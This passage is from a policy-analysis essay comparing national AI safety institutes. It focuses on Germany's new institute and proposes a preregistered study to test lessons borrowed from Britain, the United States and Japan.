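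Like the British institute, the Japanese one was personally backed by a prime minister, belongs to government and has no regulatory powers. Prime Minister Fumio Kishida ordered it in December 2023, but by the Cabinet Office's account it had still not managed to test models itself more than two years after it opened. The three features together are therefore not enough to produce an institute that tests models, which a study of Britain alone could not have shown. Wählisch's advice to Germany rightly includes what has not worked elsewhere.

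### Why a single ranking misleads

A common way to deal with many variables is to score each institute on several measures and add up the scores. The result depends on the weight given to each measure, even though it looks objective. These three institutes and their scores out of 10 are invented.

| Institute | Testing | Openness | Guidance for business |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 6 |
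| C | 2 | 5 | 10 |

With equal weights, B comes first. If testing counts for 60% of the total and the other two for 20% each, A's score is

(0.6 × 9) + (0.2 × 5) + (0.2 × 2) = 6.8

and A comes first. If guidance counts for 60%, C does.

| Weights (testing, openness, guidance) | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5.3 | 6.0 | 5.7 | B, C, A |
| 60%, 20%, 20% | 6.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 | A, B, C |
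| 20%, 20%, 60% | 4.0 | 6.0 | 7.4 | C, B, A |

Each institute ranks first under one set of weights, even though the facts about them stay the same. Choosing the weights means deciding what an institute is for. A ranking weighted mostly toward testing would place the Japanese and Canadian institutes low for not doing work that their governments had mostly assigned to others.

Scoring itself involves choices that the scores don't show, such as how many reports earn a 9, and whether an institute that tests in secret gets a low score for testing or no score at all. Scores based on public documents are also biased toward institutes whose work is more visible.

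If one institute scores at least as high as another on every measure, and higher on at least one, it ranks higher under any set of positive weights. A cautious analyst could rank only such pairs. The invented example has none, so its scores alone don't support ranking any institute above another.

### What a single institute can show

Everything so far treats each institute as one row in a table, and ten rows is a small sample. But a single institute can provide many pieces of evidence. Donald Campbell, who had earlier dismissed single case studies as almost worthless, changed his mind in *"Degrees of Freedom" and the Case Study* (1975). He argued that a theory makes many predictions about the same case, such as who did what and in which order, so a researcher who checks them all has many chances to find the theory wrong. Process tracing relies on the same idea.

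Japan is a good test case. The Cabinet Office says its institute did no in-house testing and produced only guides for companies because it had too few people and too little money. Officials asking for more of both have an interest in saying this. The rival explanation is that nobody had given the institute the job of testing, since its original plan was to rely on other institutes' evaluations.

The two explanations may be connected, since a small budget could have led to the modest remit. Planning papers from early 2024 could help to settle this. If officials decided against in-house testing before they knew the budget, the remit came first. If they cut tests from the plan after seeing the budget, the Cabinet Office is right.

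The 2026 expansion will provide more evidence, but the government is changing the institute's funding and remit together, so their effects will be hard to separate. The plan includes dedicated test equipment and evaluations of whether leading models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The ruling party also wants developers to ask the institute to test their models before release. If the institute hires its testers and builds its equipment but still receives no unreleased models, then access was a separate obstacle that money could not remove. The institute's October 2025 agreement with Anthropic covers exchanging information and developing tests, but the published summary does not mention access to models before release.

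South Korea gives early reason to doubt the claim that money is enough. In October 2025 its institute's director told Yoo that the institute would use sharply increased funding in 2026 to expand testing. Eleven months later Edaily counted six technical evaluators. The new money may have been too little, or hiring may be slow because AI companies in the country compete for the same people. Pay offers, job advertisements and recruits' start dates would show which explanation is right, and that evidence doesn't depend on how many other countries have an institute.

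Such evidence can't show how common a cause is. Even if a shortage of money explains Japan's lack of testing, it might explain nothing in Canada, where the government chose to pay outside researchers. A researcher would have to look for the same sequence of steps in each country separately. That is feasible with ten members, and the researcher would probably learn more from it than from a larger table.

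## Germany's new institute: testing borrowed lessons in advance

Germany's institute opened on 31 August 2026 as a provisional arrangement between two existing agencies. Japan's institute is already expanding, but Germany has not yet decided on its institute's permanent form, so researchers can still record their predictions before seeing the results. Outside advisers want the German institute to copy what seems to have worked in Britain and avoid what went wrong in the United States. There is little evidence for these lessons, and two of them conflict because passing the institute's findings to regulators could make companies less willing to provide their models.

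### What Germany has settled so far

Germany's National Security Council, a committee of senior ministers chaired by the chancellor, decided on 8 June to create the institute. The digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said the British institute was the model, according to DPA's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute* (2026). dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026) reported that the German institute started work in Berlin without a photo call.

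The fullest account is *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank. It describes a "virtual" first phase run by the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) and the Federal Network Agency (BNetzA). The government has promised a larger second phase, but on 27 October the Bundestag's *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026) reported that there were still no concrete plans for the institute's long-term organisation, staff or funding.

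| Choice | Settled | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | No regulatory powers | Which risks and models it will cover in the second phase |
| Legal form and pay | Nothing | Public authority or state-owned company; pay above federal scales |
| Budget | Nothing public | Most proposals are for €60–75 million a year |
| Location | Berlin for the first phase | The second phase |
| Ties to other agencies | BSI and BNetzA form the core | Whether it separates from them, and what it tells them |

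The main dispute over the mandate is how broad it should be. Bitkom's *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* (2026), a position paper from the digital industry's association, would limit the institute to researching threats to national security and sovereignty, such as cyber-attacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and mass manipulation. It argues that other bodies already deal with employment, consumer protection, data protection and ethics, and that a narrow focus would help the institute resist political pressure. Bitkom also has an interest in the outcome, because by its own account its members include nearly all the global technology companies, and some of them might prefer a tester that can't regulate them.

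Researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) favour a wider remit, which Wählisch summarises as also covering privacy, ethics, human oversight, and the use of AI in areas such as employment, healthcare and policing. CERTAIN's *Does Germany need its own AI Safety Institute?* names three DFKI researchers, Kristian Kersting, Kevin Baum and Patrick Schramowski, among the seven people who developed the concept. Baum wants the institute to be "a roof with interfaces" to AI companies, industry, government agencies and standards bodies, because one more separate centre would fragment the field further.

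The government seems to be leaning towards a broad mandate. It wants the institute to assess the opportunities of advanced AI as well as the risks, and to pass security findings to business and civil society. Pralle and colleagues would extend testing to some specialised models, such as genome-trained models that could help someone design a dangerous pathogen. They also warn that a vague mandate would itself cause problems, since a company deciding whether to share an unreleased model needs to know whether the institute might later become a regulator.

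The institute's location probably attracted more lobbying than it warranted. Saarland offered to pay the institute's rent for a time, and Bavaria campaigned for Munich. The government reportedly chose Berlin to keep the institute close to the ministries it advises.

### When a practice can be expected to transfer

The political scientist Richard Rose called this kind of borrowing *lesson-drawing*. In *What Is Lesson-Drawing?* (1991), he wrote that someone drawing a lesson has to work out how a foreign programme produces its results at home, not just admire it, and then judge what would happen if another government adopted it. Rose called the second step prospective evaluation. A lesson can also be negative, when one government sees another's mistake and avoids it.

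In *Lesson-Drawing in Public Policy* (1993), Rose listed conditions that should make a programme easier to transfer. It helps if the programme has few features unique to its home country, if the importing country has comparable institutions and resources, and if the link between cause and effect is simple.

By these standards, Germany could adopt flexible pay without much trouble. Its innovation agency, SPRIND, is already a state-owned company with unusual freedoms. A 2023 law lets SPRIND pay staff more than comparable federal employees where there are compelling reasons, and gives it flexibility over when it spends 30% of its annual federal funding. Pralle and colleagues and Bitkom both recommend a state-owned company for the AI institute, though Pralle and colleagues point out that the freedoms would come from a special law, not the legal form.

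The results of flexible pay may not transfer as well. The British institute was the first of its kind, and companies had few other governments to deal with. Each new tester takes up some of a company's time and creates another chance of a leak. A German institute with equally good staff would ask for access after about a dozen governments had set up similar bodies.

### Three lessons and the cases behind them

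Bitkom draws a lesson about pay from Britain, arguing that flexible pay leads to better staff and that better staff lead to access to companies' unreleased models. In its account, an outstanding technical head attracts an outstanding team, and flexible pay helps the institute compete with private employers. Companies then volunteer their models because they respect the team's research and benefit from its expertise.

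Britain had several other advantages that could explain the same result. Its prime minister personally helped to recruit the first researchers, and the institute had generous funding, priority access to government computers and an early start. It still paid less than private companies. Even Bitkom expects the institute's mission, agility and technical excellence to attract people more than pay does. The causation could also run the other way, if researchers join because they want to work on unreleased models. The British institute also failed to get access to Mythos 5.1 despite its good staff.

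Bitkom proposes that the government release the institute's money in stages, as the institute recruits top people. This would make the lesson harder to test, because spending would rise with the quality of the staff even if the extra money had done nothing to attract them.

The case for protecting an institute's freedom to publish comes from the United States. Wählisch cites the American institute's new name and mission in 2025 as evidence that a new government can redirect such a body. He recommends stable funding, transparent research priorities and freedom to publish inconvenient findings. The halt to the American institute's reports in June 2026 is an even better example of why that freedom may need protection. This argument assumes that the reports would have continued if a rule had protected them.

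That is doubtful, because American officials also moved the review of leading models to other agencies, and a right to publish does little for an institute that no longer has the important results. The British institute kept publishing without a law of its own to protect it, which suggests that political support may matter more than formal guarantees. A state-owned company would not solve the problem either because, as Pralle and colleagues explain, the federal government would be the sole shareholder and could give the director instructions. To protect publication, the law or the company's articles would have to bar the government from giving instructions about it.

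Britain has no formal route from finding to action, and Wählisch wants Germany to learn from this by deciding in advance which authority can demand a correction, when the institute must involve the BSI, the BNetzA or the EU's AI Office, and when it should inform the public. The causal claim is that companies would then repair faults they would otherwise leave alone.

The British record provides only weak support, because companies made the known repairs of 2025 voluntarily. In Germany, the effect of a national route would also be hard to separate from that of the EU's powers. A company might make a repair because it feared EU enforcement, whatever German law required.

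This lesson also conflicts with the one about access. The BNetzA coordinates enforcement of the AI Act in Germany and can ask the European Commission to use its powers over a model's developer. Pralle and colleagues worry that companies will share less if their information can reach the BNetzA. They suggest that the institute might give the two agencies only general findings that do not identify a developer, but no authority can order a repair based on such findings. As a compromise, the institute could give the company a fixed time to repair a serious fault before reporting it to anyone else. Security researchers already do something similar with software flaws.

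### A study that starts before the second phase

The study outlined here is new, and its numbers are illustrative. It is too late to make predictions about the institute's opening, but its first phase can serve as a baseline. Researchers would need to publish their predictions before the government chooses the permanent legal form, because that choice will probably determine the pay rules and may determine the rest.

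They should ask each adviser for two forecasts, one for each choice the government might make. Suppose a believer in flexible pay thinks Germany has a 60% chance of testing a leading closed model before release within two years if it adopts flexible pay, and a 20% chance if it does not. A sceptic says 30% either way. The difference between an adviser's two forecasts is the effect that he or she expects. If Germany adopts flexible pay and gets the model, the odds that the believer is right rise by a factor of

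0.6 ÷ 0.3 = 2

If it doesn't get the model, they fall by a factor of

0.4 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 0.57

Neither result would settle the argument, and nobody could check the 20% forecast, because Germany would have adopted flexible pay. To refute a lesson, researchers need a result that its supporters agree in advance would be very unlikely if the lesson were right. The table proposes some results that would each refute a strong version of a lesson, in which the practice is either enough by itself or indispensable.

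| Lesson | If Germany adopts it, the lesson fails if | If Germany does not, the lesson fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible pay brings access | Skilled staff fill most technical posts, but no company provides a leading model before release | The institute recruits well and gets such models anyway |
| Protected publication keeps reports coming | Ministers still manage to block a report | The institute keeps publishing findings that embarrass its own government |
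| A formal route brings repairs | Companies repair no larger a share of serious faults than in Britain | Companies make expensive repairs at the institute's request alone |

The terms need definitions that nobody can change later. A "leading model" could be any new model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google that beats its maker's previous best score on a named public index. To make publication measurable, the institute would have to keep a public register of every completed evaluation, with a date and a neutral title, because outsiders can't otherwise count the reports that ministers block. The register of faults and retests suggested earlier would be enough to measure repairs if it also included a severity rating for each fault.

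Researchers could usefully compare Germany's institute with three others, asking each the same standard questions. A comparison with Britain's would show whether a loss of access was peculiar to Germany. Japan's is also growing from a small base, but outside the EU. France's is subject to the same EU law as Germany's and is also made up of existing public bodies. However, the French and German governments agreed in July that their institutes would cooperate, according to Telecompaper's *Germany and France deepen partnership on AI safety and security*, so any German success might help the French institute too.

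Reviews could take place one, two and four years after the government adopts a permanent legal form. The last would fall after the next federal election, which is due by early 2029. If the government has not chosen a form by the end of 2028, the researchers should report that the test never took place, rather than treat the first phase as a substitute.

### What preregistration can and cannot fix

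Preregistration, which the Network's guidance already calls best practice for model tests, would guard this study against explanations that researchers fit to the results afterwards. Suppose they collect ten independent measures of the institute's success, and each has a 20% chance of looking good by luck. The chance that at least one looks good is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

A supporter who can choose the measure later will therefore nearly always find a favorable result, compared with a 20% chance of getting one by luck if the measure is named in advance.

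Medicine provides some evidence that this matters. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined 55 large, publicly funded American trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit. Of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register their main measure in advance, only 2 did. Other changes may have contributed, such as better standard treatment that left new drugs less room to help.

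Preregistration doesn't create more cases or remove confounds. If one German law introduces flexible pay, protected publication and a formal route together, researchers won't be able to separate their effects on the institute's overall success. They could still check the intermediate steps, such as whether candidates who had refused an offer on ordinary pay accepted a higher one.

It also can't stop companies from changing their policies halfway through. The plan can include a rule for some of these changes, such as leaving a model out of Germany's score if the company also withholds it from the British institute. Such a rule would have handled the American request of September 2026, but it wouldn't help if a company refused only Germany, perhaps because of a trade dispute. In that case, researchers would have to add a dated and clearly labeled explanation afterward, and readers should trust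 it less than the original predictions.

A change of government would affect the three tests differently. New ministers might cut the budget or replace the director, which would make it hard to tell whether flexible pay had failed or had never been properly tried. But a change of government would be the best available test of the freedom to publish, because that protection matters most when ministers dislike the institute's findings.
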